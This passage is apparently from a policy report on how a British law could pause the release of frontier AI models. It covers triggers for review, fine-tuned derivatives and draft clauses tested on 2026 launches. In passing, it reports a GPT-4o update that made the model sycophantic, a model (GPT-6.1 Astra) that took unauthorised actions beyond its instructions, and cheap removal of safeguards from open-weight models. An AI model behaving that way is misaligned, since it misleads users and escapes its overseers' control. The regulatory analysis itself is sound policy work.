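Fully evaluating every update would take too long. The *Code of Practice* instead uses lighter, often automated tests at "trigger points", which a company can define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computation per answer or the tools available to the model. The results can lead to a fuller assessment. A standstill could work the same way, with quick tests for most updates and a review for those that fail.

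### Changes to safeguards

A safeguard trigger applies when the developer weakens or removes a protection that the clearance relied on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including training the model to behave well, blocking dangerous use and monitoring. Reviewers might clear a model with strong hacking skills because a filter blocks most attempts to use them. If the developer then turns the filter off for a group of customers, those customers have a model that the reviewers never cleared for them, even though its weights and name are the same.

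Removing a whole layer is easy to define and should always trigger a review. Adjustments are harder, because developers tune filters constantly and often can't tell at once whether a change has made a filter stronger or weaker. An adjusted filter may stop blocking nurses who ask about overdoses but let through more questions from people who want to poison somebody. A change may also improve how a filter works in English while making it less reliable in Welsh.

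Developers and reviewers would therefore often disagree about whether a safeguard has become "weaker". The reviewers could instead keep a private set of dangerous requests and rerun it after each significant adjustment. The update would need a fresh review if the number of requests that got through exceeded the number at clearance by more than an agreed margin. The set has to stay private and change regularly, because otherwise a developer could train the filter on those requests.

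This trigger would miss changes unrelated to misuse. OpenAI did not switch off a filter when it updated GPT-4o, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model did on its own initiative.

### What counts as a material change

Drafters often use a general word such as "material" or "substantial" instead of choosing among these triggers. The word can cover every kind of change, including unforeseen ones, but somebody has to decide whether a particular change qualifies.

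SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" but doesn't define that phrase. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", so each company sets its own test. The resulting practice may spread, since Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance around the world. A UK body could avoid some disputes by starting from definitions that the same companies already use in California.

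The EU's *Code of Practice* uses a different test. A company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, behaviour or tools, for instance through further training or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
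- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were materially inaccurate

California's test is how much the model has changed, while the EU's is whether the reasons for accepting the model still hold. A few new sentences in a system prompt hardly make a model "substantially modified" in ordinary English, but they can undermine the case for its safety if that case relied on the old prompt. The EU wording suits a standstill better because it directs reviewers back to what they cleared and why. The committee of MPs that wants a power to halt deployment uses the phrase "material changes", which a drafter could define either way.

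If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update to its report, the code requires it to finish a full risk assessment and update the report before users get the change. But no outsider has to agree with the assessment. The AI Office normally gets access to the updated report within five business days after the company confirms it. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it first supplies an interim report. The AI Office may read about the change after the public has begun to use it. A standstill would have to ensure that the regulator reads about any change that needs a review before the public can use it.

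The EU and Californian tests both leave the first decision to the developer. The developer knows the most about the change but also has the most to gain from calling it minor. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o case supports this argument even without bad faith, since OpenAI looked at the test results and thought the update was fine. A hold would also give developers a financial reason to reach the same conclusion.

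The developer still has to make the first judgement about whether an update is material, since no authority could examine every edit to every prompt. The statute can limit the damage from a wrong judgement if it requires the developer to record its reasons, lists changes that always count as material, and lets the reviewing body call in an update that the developer thought was minor. During the review, users would go back to the last cleared version.

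The table shows how each trigger applies to the three cases, assuming that reviewers had cleared the original model at launch and reviewed it every six months since. Several entries are judgements because the companies have published only part of what they changed.

| Trigger | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Grok instructions, July 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version name | No | No | Yes |
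| Training compute of at least a third of the original | Very unlikely | No | Unknown |
| Measured gain in ability | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Worse results on behaviour tests | Only if a test covered sycophancy | Yes, if xAI reran the tests after changing the prompt | Yes |
| Weaker safeguards | Doubtful | Arguable | Unknown |
| Six months since the last review | No | No | No |
| Developer's judgement | No | No | Probably |
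| Reasons for clearance undermined | Yes, if they covered sycophancy | Yes, if they relied on the old prompt | Yes |

No trigger based only on names, dates or computing power would have covered more than one of the cases. Behaviour tests do best, but someone has to run them even after a change as small as a new prompt. A sensible approach would use the EU's question about the reasons for clearance as the legal test, and answer it for ordinary updates with quick tests of ability, behaviour and safeguards. It would always require a review when a developer removes a layer of safeguards or gives the model a new power to act without human approval.

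### Small changes that add up

A developer can make a large change in small steps that each stay below the threshold for review, whether it means to or not. Suppose an update needs a review if it raises a test score by more than 10%, and the developer makes six updates that each raise the score by 8%. None of them needs a review, but the final score is about 59% higher than at the start (1.08^6 ≈ 1.59). Filters can weaken in the same way if each adjustment lets through a few more dangerous requests than the last.

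The statute can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that reviewers cleared, instead of with the version just before it. In the example, the second update would then need a review, because the first two together raise the score by almost 17%. Where the law counts training compute, it should count all the compute used since clearance. Anthropic's rule on six months of accumulated improvements was an earlier attempt to address the same problem.

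Reviewers need a working copy of the cleared version to compare with the update. The developer should therefore have to keep that version's weights, system prompt, filters and scaffold, because an old score is of little use once the test has changed. Storing them costs a frontier developer almost nothing. Running both versions through new tests costs more, but it helps show whether a higher score comes from a better model or an easier test.

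Only a full review should reset the baseline for comparison. If passing the quick tests also reset it, drift could begin again from a higher starting point each time.

### Urgent safety fixes

If OpenAI had needed clearance to fix GPT-4o in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people might have kept using the sycophantic version while reviewers considered the new system prompt. Security flaws are even more urgent, because once criminals learn how to get round a filter, the developer has to change it within hours.

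Developers should never need permission to return to a version that reviewers have already cleared, turn off a tool, lower a limit on computation or withdraw the model, since these steps only remove something. They should keep the last cleared version ready for use, because a long wait for a rollback makes it tempting to patch the faulty version instead.

A new patch is riskier than a rollback, since nobody outside the company has tested it. It may also have side effects. For example, a model trained to refuse more requests about malware may stop helping the people who defend against it. The exemption could let the developer apply a patch immediately if its purpose is to reduce a specific danger, it adds no new abilities, and the developer notifies the reviewing body within a day. Quick tests would follow within a week or two, and the body could order a rollback if the patch had made matters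 worse.

An exemption for "safety" updates would invite abuse, because almost any update makes a model better behaved in some respect. Its developer could have presented GPT-6.2 Astra as the safe replacement for GPT-6.1. The exemption should therefore cover only the repair, and a developer that ships a more capable model with it should have to seek clearance for the whole update. A developer that can't separate the two can restore the old version while it waits for clearance.

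### Change plans approved in advance

Reviewers can also agree to some updates before the developer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. A significant change to a device normally needs a new application, but makers of software that learns from data wanted to improve it regularly. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device.

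In its guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks for a plan in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might have permission to train it on scans from new types of scanner, provided that it still finds a stated share of strokes. The maker would have to apply again to make the software detect tumours too. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published principles for such plans with the FDA and its Canadian counterpart in 2023.

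A frontier developer could submit a similar plan when it first seeks clearance. The plan might allow monthly training to correct factual errors and adjust tone, changes to parts of the system prompt that don't concern safety, and small increases in computation per answer. It would specify the tests for each kind of change and the results that would end permission. The EU's *Code of Practice* already asks companies to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months, how future versions may differ in ability and behaviour, and which new safeguards they plan. That description doesn't authorise any changes, but it contains much of what a change plan would need.

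The comparison with medical devices is weakest when it comes to predicting what an update will change. Stroke software does one job, and doctors can check its answers. A frontier model can improve at things its developer never meant to teach it, and greater persistence made GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within its instructions. The limits on test results therefore matter more than the list of planned changes. A plan for GPT-6 Astra could have set a maximum rate of unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra would then have gone to the reviewers automatically if it exceeded that rate, regardless of OpenAI's own assessment.

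Plans would also save the reviewing body a good deal of work, since it could approve a year's minor updates at once and inspect a sample of them later. The committee of MPs argues that regulation "will need to become more flexible" to keep pace with the technology, and plans are one way to provide that flexibility without leaving every decision to the company. But a permission based on old tests becomes unreliable as a model changes. Each plan should end after a fixed period, perhaps six months, or sooner if the model shows a serious ability or fault that the reviewers didn't know about when they approved the plan.

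## Fine-tuned and derived models made by others

Other companies and individuals also change models after clearance, often without the original developer's knowledge. A standstill that bound only the developer would miss many of these changes, but treating every fine-tune as a new frontier model would mean thousands of small firms needed a review. The drafter has to decide when someone else's change counts as a release event and who is responsible for it.

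### Three ways to make a derived model

A customer can fine-tune a model through the developer's service. A hospital might upload a few thousand clinical letters, and the developer would train a private version on its own servers. The hospital chooses the data, but only the developer can run the new version or switch it off, so the developer performs the release event when it starts answering requests with that version. If the hospital sells that version inside a product, it also has an integrator's duties.

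A firm can download published weights, train them further and sell the result, usually as a hosted service. The original developer may never hear about it and can't stop it. The firm carries out the release event, because it has its own copy of the model and decides who may use it.

A hobbyist can download the same weights, remove the safeguards and post the altered file publicly, possibly without selling it or giving a real name. The upload is a new publication of weights and is as irreversible as the original.

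While a base model is on hold, the hold should also cover every model derived from it. Otherwise the developer could serve British customers a lightly fine-tuned copy. The right rule is less clear once reviewers have cleared the base model.

### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't say when the person who did it becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer this in four steps:

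1. Establish who made the change. If the original provider made it, or someone acting for the provider did, there is no new model. For fine-tuning through an API, an important factor may be who controls the weights.
2. Ask whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Only then does the modifier become a provider.
3. As an indicator of such a change, compare the training compute. The modifier is presumed to be a provider if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.
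4. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk (the Act's class for the most advanced models), and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a base model trained with 10^25, and about 3.3 × 10^26 for one trained with 10^27. A modifier who couldn't find out or estimate the base model's compute would use the fixed threshold of 3.3 × 10^24, which is a hundred times lower than the threshold for the larger model. For a base model without systemic risk, the fixed threshold is 3.3 × 10^22.

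The threshold rises with the size of the base model because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. To reach it, a modifier usually has to train on about a third as much data as the original developer used, and very few do. The European Commission says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document the modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy for it, but doesn't have to document the whole model. If the base model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August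 deadline* points out.

### Cursor's Composer models

Composer 2, a coding model that Anysphere launched in March 2026 for its programming tool Cursor, is one of the few known models that seem to cross the line. It is based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Anysphere first trained Kimi further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that imitated real Cursor sessions.

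Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training made up the rest, so it used about three times as much compute as the base model, or nine times the Commission's threshold. For its successor, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page gives the company's share as 85%, or about 5.7 times the base model's compute.

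Robinson gave a ratio rather than a number of operations, but public figures allow a rough estimate. The guidelines approximate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, says that the earlier Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and a model page from NVIDIA gives about 15 trillion more for K2.5:

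6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

The one-third threshold for this base model is about 2 × 10^24, and Cursor's training for Composer 2 would have used about 1.8 × 10^25. The finished model would total about 2.3 × 10^25, well above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the base model is below that level. A British rule that classified models only by their base would have treated Composer 2 as a version of a weaker model.

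Two legal arguments could still keep Anysphere from becoming a provider. One is that some of its reinforcement learning compute might not count. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, and reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute to generate the model's attempts at each task. But Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if excluding that compute removed about 89% of Anysphere's total.

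The better argument is that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, because Cursor specialised it for software engineering. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute was used to train them. A standstill limited to general-purpose models would have the same gap, which would be serious because skill at programming is closely related to skill at hacking. The statute should cover specialised models built from general-purpose ones.

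Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. Because that model would not be built on another developer's base model, Cursor and SpaceXAI would be its original developers.

### California's fixed threshold

California's legislature passed a different rule in August 2024, in SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a fine-tuned model would have been a new "covered model" if its base was a covered model and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have been its developer. The base model would normally have been covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

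For the smallest covered base, the Californian and EU lines nearly coincide. They move apart as models grow, because California's stays fixed:

| Compute used for the base | EU line | SB 1047 line |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | None, because the base is not covered |
| Just over 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

SB 1047 would not have applied to Composer 2 or Composer 2.5, because Kimi is too small to be a covered model. This is true of Composer 2.5 even though Cursor's own training for it comes to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations on the same rough estimate.

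For fine-tunes below its compute threshold, SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for "covered model derivatives", including taking reasonable care that they didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition of a derivative appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every fine-tune that costs $10 million or less, including the kind hobbyists make. An earlier text, summarised in an analysis for the California State Assembly, defined covered fine-tunes by compute alone, so the problem may have arisen when legislators added the cost condition.

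### What a few thousand dollars can change

Both thresholds are far too high to detect the removal of safeguards. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China says that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) for a few thousand dollars of computing. According to the report's figures, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the share of requests that the model refused fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

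If an hour on an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2, that $4,400 buys 2,200 hours. At the speed and utilisation in one of the Commission's worked examples, this is about 4 × 10^21 operations, which is less than 1/800 of the EU line for a base model trained with 10^25 operations and also below the strictest of the Commission's fixed thresholds. The earlier experiments on Meta's Llama 2, which cost under $200, would be further below both.

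There is less evidence that cheap fine-tuning can add a dangerous skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories are fine-tuning their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks, but gives no costs. Tools can also add a skill without training. According to press accounts cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn used an open-source penetration-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

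Cursor's Composer 2 shows that reviewing a base model may not reveal what further training can achieve, although Cursor's training was expensive. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that training improved the best of several attempts as well as the average, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. This is some evidence against the view, which some researchers hold, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If that view is right, reviewers could find these abilities by giving the base model many attempts at each task.

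A compute line can therefore identify a heavily retrained model such as Composer, but it can't show that a lightly altered one is safe.

### Making the original developer responsible

One remedy is to make the original developer responsible for derived models that it could have foreseen. This works well for fine-tuning through the developer's own service, because the developer can check the training data, rerun the safety tests on the customer's version and refuse to run that version if it fails.

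A developer that publishes a model's weights can act only before publication. It can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals, and the fine-tuning tests before publication would cover that, but it can't foresee everything a firm with a large computing budget might do. The European Commission defends its one-third rule on the same ground, that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. If the statute held developers liable for every later version, few would publish weights. SB 1047 was drafted more carefully in one respect, because its requirement that developers be able to shut models down covered only models they controlled.

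A small firm that fine-tunes a model would have no paperwork under this remedy, but it could lose the service or pay more for it. A clinic might also object to the developer inspecting its patients' letters. Small open-weight developers would bear the burden directly. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* reports that many large technology companies opposed SB 1047 or tried to weaken it, partly because of concern about startups and open-source developers.

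### Making the modifier responsible

The statute could instead bind whoever changed the model, once the modified model reaches a set level of capability. This addresses the danger most directly and would cover Composer regardless of how Cursor counted its compute. But it would burden small firms. A three-person company that fine-tunes a model to write appointment reminders cannot test whether the changes made it better at hacking, and the reviewing body can't hand out its private tests. The duty to submit a model for testing should therefore apply only to modifiers who train it in a listed field, such as hacking or biology, who deliberately weaken its safeguards, or who use more than a set amount of compute.

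A trigger based on scale of supply is much easier to apply, and small firms would have no obligations until they reached the threshold. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 already contains one, which a user quotes in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. A company must display the name "Kimi K2.5" if its product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

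Scale is a poor guide to danger, though. Airbnb uses a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Bot Mutiny, but this use has little obvious potential for catastrophe. A hobbyist's model that never refuses requests earns nothing and may have only a few hundred users, yet any of them could do serious harm with it. Scale is a better guide to which firms can afford a full review than to which models need one.

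### Exempting derived models of a cleared base

The cheapest rule for small firms would exempt any model derived from a cleared base model unless its safeguards have changed. Most fine-tunes teach a model a house style or a specialist vocabulary, and reviewing them would achieve very little.

Under the condition about safeguards, a hospital could weaken a model's refusals by accident and lose its exemption without knowing. The statute could let a modifier rely on the exemption if it ran a short refusal test supplied by the reviewing body and the result stayed within a set margin of the base model's. The test would take perhaps an afternoon of a hospital technician's time, and a hosting company could run it automatically.

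Some base models have few safeguards for a modifier to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Reviewers could clear such a model only if they judged it safe without refusals, so the condition about safeguards would add nothing. The exemption should therefore also end when a modifier trains the model in one of the listed fields.

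A bigger difficulty is that British reviewers may never have cleared the base model. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year, according to the House report. Their developers may never ask for a UK review, and a British startup shouldn't have to pay for a review of Qwen before fine-tuning it. The reviewing body could examine the most popular open models on its own initiative and publish the results, which would spread the cost over everyone who builds on them.

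Exempting fine-tuned and derived models is the best default, provided that anyone who weakens a model's safeguards or trains it in a listed field must seek clearance. The original developer would be responsible for fine-tuning on its own service. A compute threshold like the EU's could trigger a duty to notify the reviewing body. Under that rule, the body would have been told about Composer 2, but heavily trained models would not all have to wait for clearance.

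### Who could be ordered to stop

| Route | Who could be ordered to stop | What would remain available |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tunes through the developer's service | The developer, for one version or for the whole service; the customer, for any product that uses it | The cleared base |
| Firm trains published weights and sells hosted access | The firm, or the cloud company that runs the model for it | The published base and other firms' versions |
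| Hobbyist reposts an altered file | The hobbyist, if identifiable and in Britain; British sites that host the file | Copies people have already downloaded, and foreign sites |

Composer would be fairly easy to stop because Cursor offers it only in its own products. Fireworks, an American company, could also help stop it. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks' hosted training and inference platform. An order to Moonshot would be far less useful, because Moonshot can't delete the weights it has published.

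Stopping a base model that many companies have built on would take longer. Bot Mutiny reports that the food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees it could replace Chinese models almost immediately in most of its uses, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. An order about a base model should therefore bar new derived models at once and give existing users time to switch, unless the danger is urgent.

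The authority also has to know which models share a base. Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and the connection came out only after outsiders found traces of it. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". The House report recommends a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. A duty to name the base would take an honest firm almost no effort to meet, but a hobbyist who wanted to hide a file's origin could ignore it. Reviewers would therefore still need technical ways to recognise altered copies.

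## Three draft definitions tested on the releases of 2026

Applying a definition to models that developers have already built can reveal its gaps. The three clauses below are illustrations to be tested this way. They leave out penalties, appeals and time limits, and they assume that Parliament has defined "frontier model" and set up a reviewing body.

### Three illustrative clauses

The narrow clause covers only a public launch in Britain:

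> A developer must not make a frontier model available to the public in the United Kingdom for the first time until the reviewing body has cleared it.

The middle clause also covers previews and published weights:

> Until the reviewing body has cleared a frontier model, its developer must not (a) supply it to anyone outside the developer, in any country, except a tester, or (b) publish its weights.

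The broad clause adds internal use to the middle clause:

> or (c) rely on its output or actions for any purpose except training or evaluating it.

Under all three definitions, a model needs clearance if the reviewing body has not already cleared a model with that name and version number.

The middle clause applies "in any country" because a clause limited to supply in the UK might not have covered Mythos Preview, whose named partners included no British company. Britain could enforce the wider wording only against developers that want British customers.

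### The clauses applied to nine models

The table is based on the assumptions that the law was in force all year, every model counted as a frontier model and each developer wanted British customers. The Chinese open-weight example is Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The last row covers an internal model that OpenAI has not released. It disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

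| Model | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Not held: only selected organisations had access | Held: partners used it on their own systems | Held from the first real use inside Anthropic, perhaps six weeks earlier |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | Held: it was open to the public | Held, perhaps before 9 June, because some customers had early access | Held from the first real internal use |
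| GLM-5.2, June | Unclear: people in Britain could download it, but the clause does not mention weights | Held on paper: Z.ai published the weights | Held on paper, from the first real internal use |
| Muse Wonder, 12 October | Unclear: it depends on whether British developers could sign up | Held: outside developers had API access | Held from the first real internal use |
| Muse Ember, by 9 November | Unclear, for the same reason | Held: people outside Meta could use it | Held from the first real internal use |
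| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | Held: it was open to the public | Held: customers are outsiders | Held earlier: engineers worked with it before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Unclear: only approved organisations had access, but it shares Fable's weights | Held: approved organisations are outsiders | Held earlier, as for Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Held: the apps and the API opened together | Held: customers are outsiders | Held, probably earlier |
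| OpenAI's mathematics model, December | Not held: the public can't use it | Not held: OpenAI shared the proofs, not the model | Unclear: the proofs could be research or a test |

The narrow clause clearly holds three of the nine models, misses two and leaves four in doubt. The middle clause holds eight and misses one. The broad clause holds the same eight and possibly the ninth, so its main effect on these cases is to start the hold sooner.

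The narrow clause does worst on the two Claude models released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lacks them and is only for authorised organisations (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). If a court took "model" to mean a product, the narrow clause would stop the version with safeguards and let the version without them reach customers.

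The middle clause is unclear because it doesn't define "tester". Before Fable 5 launched, the payments company Stripe used it to update a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic calls this "early testing", and Stripe did learn what the model could do, but it also got the engineering work done.

The same difficulty arises when developers use their own models internally. Anthropic writes that during "prerelease testing" Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If Anthropic kept the migrated software, the broad clause would have applied from then on. OpenAI said on launch day that many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model in the same family as Astra, as their default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra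 and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Those employees had probably been using Sol for real work before that day.

The broad clause might do more harm than good for the mathematics model. Proving a hard theorem is a reasonable test of a model, and publishing the proof lets outsiders check the result. A developer should not have to keep a proof secret because it might count as "reliance". An exception for publishing a model's output as research would fix this, provided the output is not itself dangerous, as working exploit code would be.

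Meta's two models raise a different problem. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026) presents Muse Wonder as one of the company's most capable models. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index and Muse Ember 36, at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. If a frontier model has to be near the highest level of capability, neither Meta model may qualify, and all three clauses would miss both. Exempting a model because it is cheap would still be risky. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Astra and Sol both meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, although Sol costs a quarter as much per token.

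### Changing the trigger

With a capability-gain trigger, the middle clause would probably not hold Muse Ember, which scored below the model Meta had launched a few weeks earlier. It would still hold GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 22 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an OpenAI test of exploiting software flaws. Rojas adds that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first OpenAI release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. A six-month trigger would hold a model only if it launched on a review date.

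The choice of trigger matters more over a whole year. Anthropic is a convenient example because its *Release notes* give dates for 11 of its 2026 launches. Mythos Preview in April and the 9 November launch bring the total to 13.

The table also shows which launches would need a review under a capability-gain trigger. A launch qualifies if the model appears more capable overall than every Claude model already available to the same kind of user. This judgement is based on Anthropic's descriptions and scores because no single test covers all 13.

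| Launch in 2026 | Capability gain? |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | Yes: an upgrade to Anthropic's "smartest model" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February | No: the best Sonnet model, but Sonnet is a cheaper line |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April | Yes: far better at finding and exploiting flaws |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | Yes: better than Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview was not public |
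| Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | Yes: better than Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Yes: Fable 5 exceeded every earlier public Claude model |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 30 June | No: a cheaper line |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Doubtful: close to Fable 5 overall |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Yes: the new top models |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Yes, on its test scores |
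| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September | No: a cheaper companion to Opus 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 7 October | No: a small model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Yes: the new top models |

Eight launches qualify, and Opus 5 might be a ninth. Anthropic said it came "close to" Fable 5, while the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as better at many tasks.

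Opus 5.5 is the most instructive entry because a trigger that relied on product tiers or on the wording of announcements would have missed it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results in which Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 on 14 of 15 measures, although Anthropic introduced it as performing "at the level of" Fable 5.1 on most work. Opus 5.5 belongs to the company's second tier, but on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 67.6% without safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier.

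The count also depends on what reviewers compare each model with. If they compared each one with its own predecessor, nearly all 13 would probably count as gains. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would no longer count if reviewers compared public models with Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 would be doubtful because Mythos 5 was only "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the preview. That comparison would be a mistake, because clearing a model for about 50 vetted organisations is weak evidence that it is safe for the public.

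### Days on hold

The day count rests on these assumptions:

- The middle clause applies, so Mythos Preview counts. The narrow clause would give one review fewer.
- Fable and Mythos models launched on the same day share one review.
- Each hold starts on the day Anthropic announced the model and runs for its full length.
- Anthropic would have finished each model on the same date with or without the law.
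- Under the six-month trigger, reviews start on 5 February and 5 August.

The first figure in each cell is the total length of all the holds. The second is the number of calendar days on which at least one model was on hold.

| Trigger | Reviews | 14-day holds | 30-day holds | 60-day holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name or version | 13 | 182 / 160 | 390 / 264 | 780 / 337 |
| Capability gain | 8 | 112 / 105 | 240 / 192 | 480 / 312 |
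| Every six months | 2 | 28 / 28 | 60 / 60 | 120 / 120 |

Anthropic launched a model every 23 days on average, so 30-day holds on every newly named model would often overlap. At least two models would be on hold on 108 days, including 18 days with three. At least one would be on hold every day from 28 May to 22 August. The capability-gain trigger would cut the days with overlapping holds to 48. If it also counted Opus 5, both of its totals for 30-day holds would rise by 30 days.

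British customers would keep access to the cleared models throughout. They would get each held model a month after customers elsewhere, or at the same time if Anthropic delayed the launch worldwide.

With 14-day holds on every new name, holds would overlap on only 22 days. With 60-day holds, at least one model would be on hold every day from 5 February 2026 to 7 January 2027. Opus 4.8 would be ready before reviewers had cleared Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 before they had cleared Opus 4.8. Reviewers would then clear Opus 5 on 22 September, the day Opus 5.5 was ready. In practice, Anthropic would probably withdraw some models from the queue and submit only their successors, so the total of 780 days overstates the reviewers' work.

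The six-month trigger would pick the wrong models, although it looks the least burdensome. Its reviews would cover Opus 4.6 in February but miss Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 in June. The next review would fall on 5 August, when Anthropic launched nothing, so it would either restrict nothing or take a model away from existing users. A separate six-month clock for each model would be worse. Five models would have come due for review by the end of November, most of them after Anthropic had replaced them. One of them, Opus 4.8, still answers most of the cybersecurity questions that Fable 5.2's filters divert, so suspending it for a review would have removed part of the newer model's safeguards.

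The US order of June gives a rough check on the assumed lengths. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the return of public access to 1 July, 19 days later. In between, Anthropic and the government examined a report from Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter, and CAISI tested it. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. A full review of a new model would cover more than one reported weakness, so 14 days may be too short.

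Starting the clock at internal use would cut these totals sharply, but the number of reviews would stay the same, and other developers would also submit models.

### Ways round the clauses, and wording to close them

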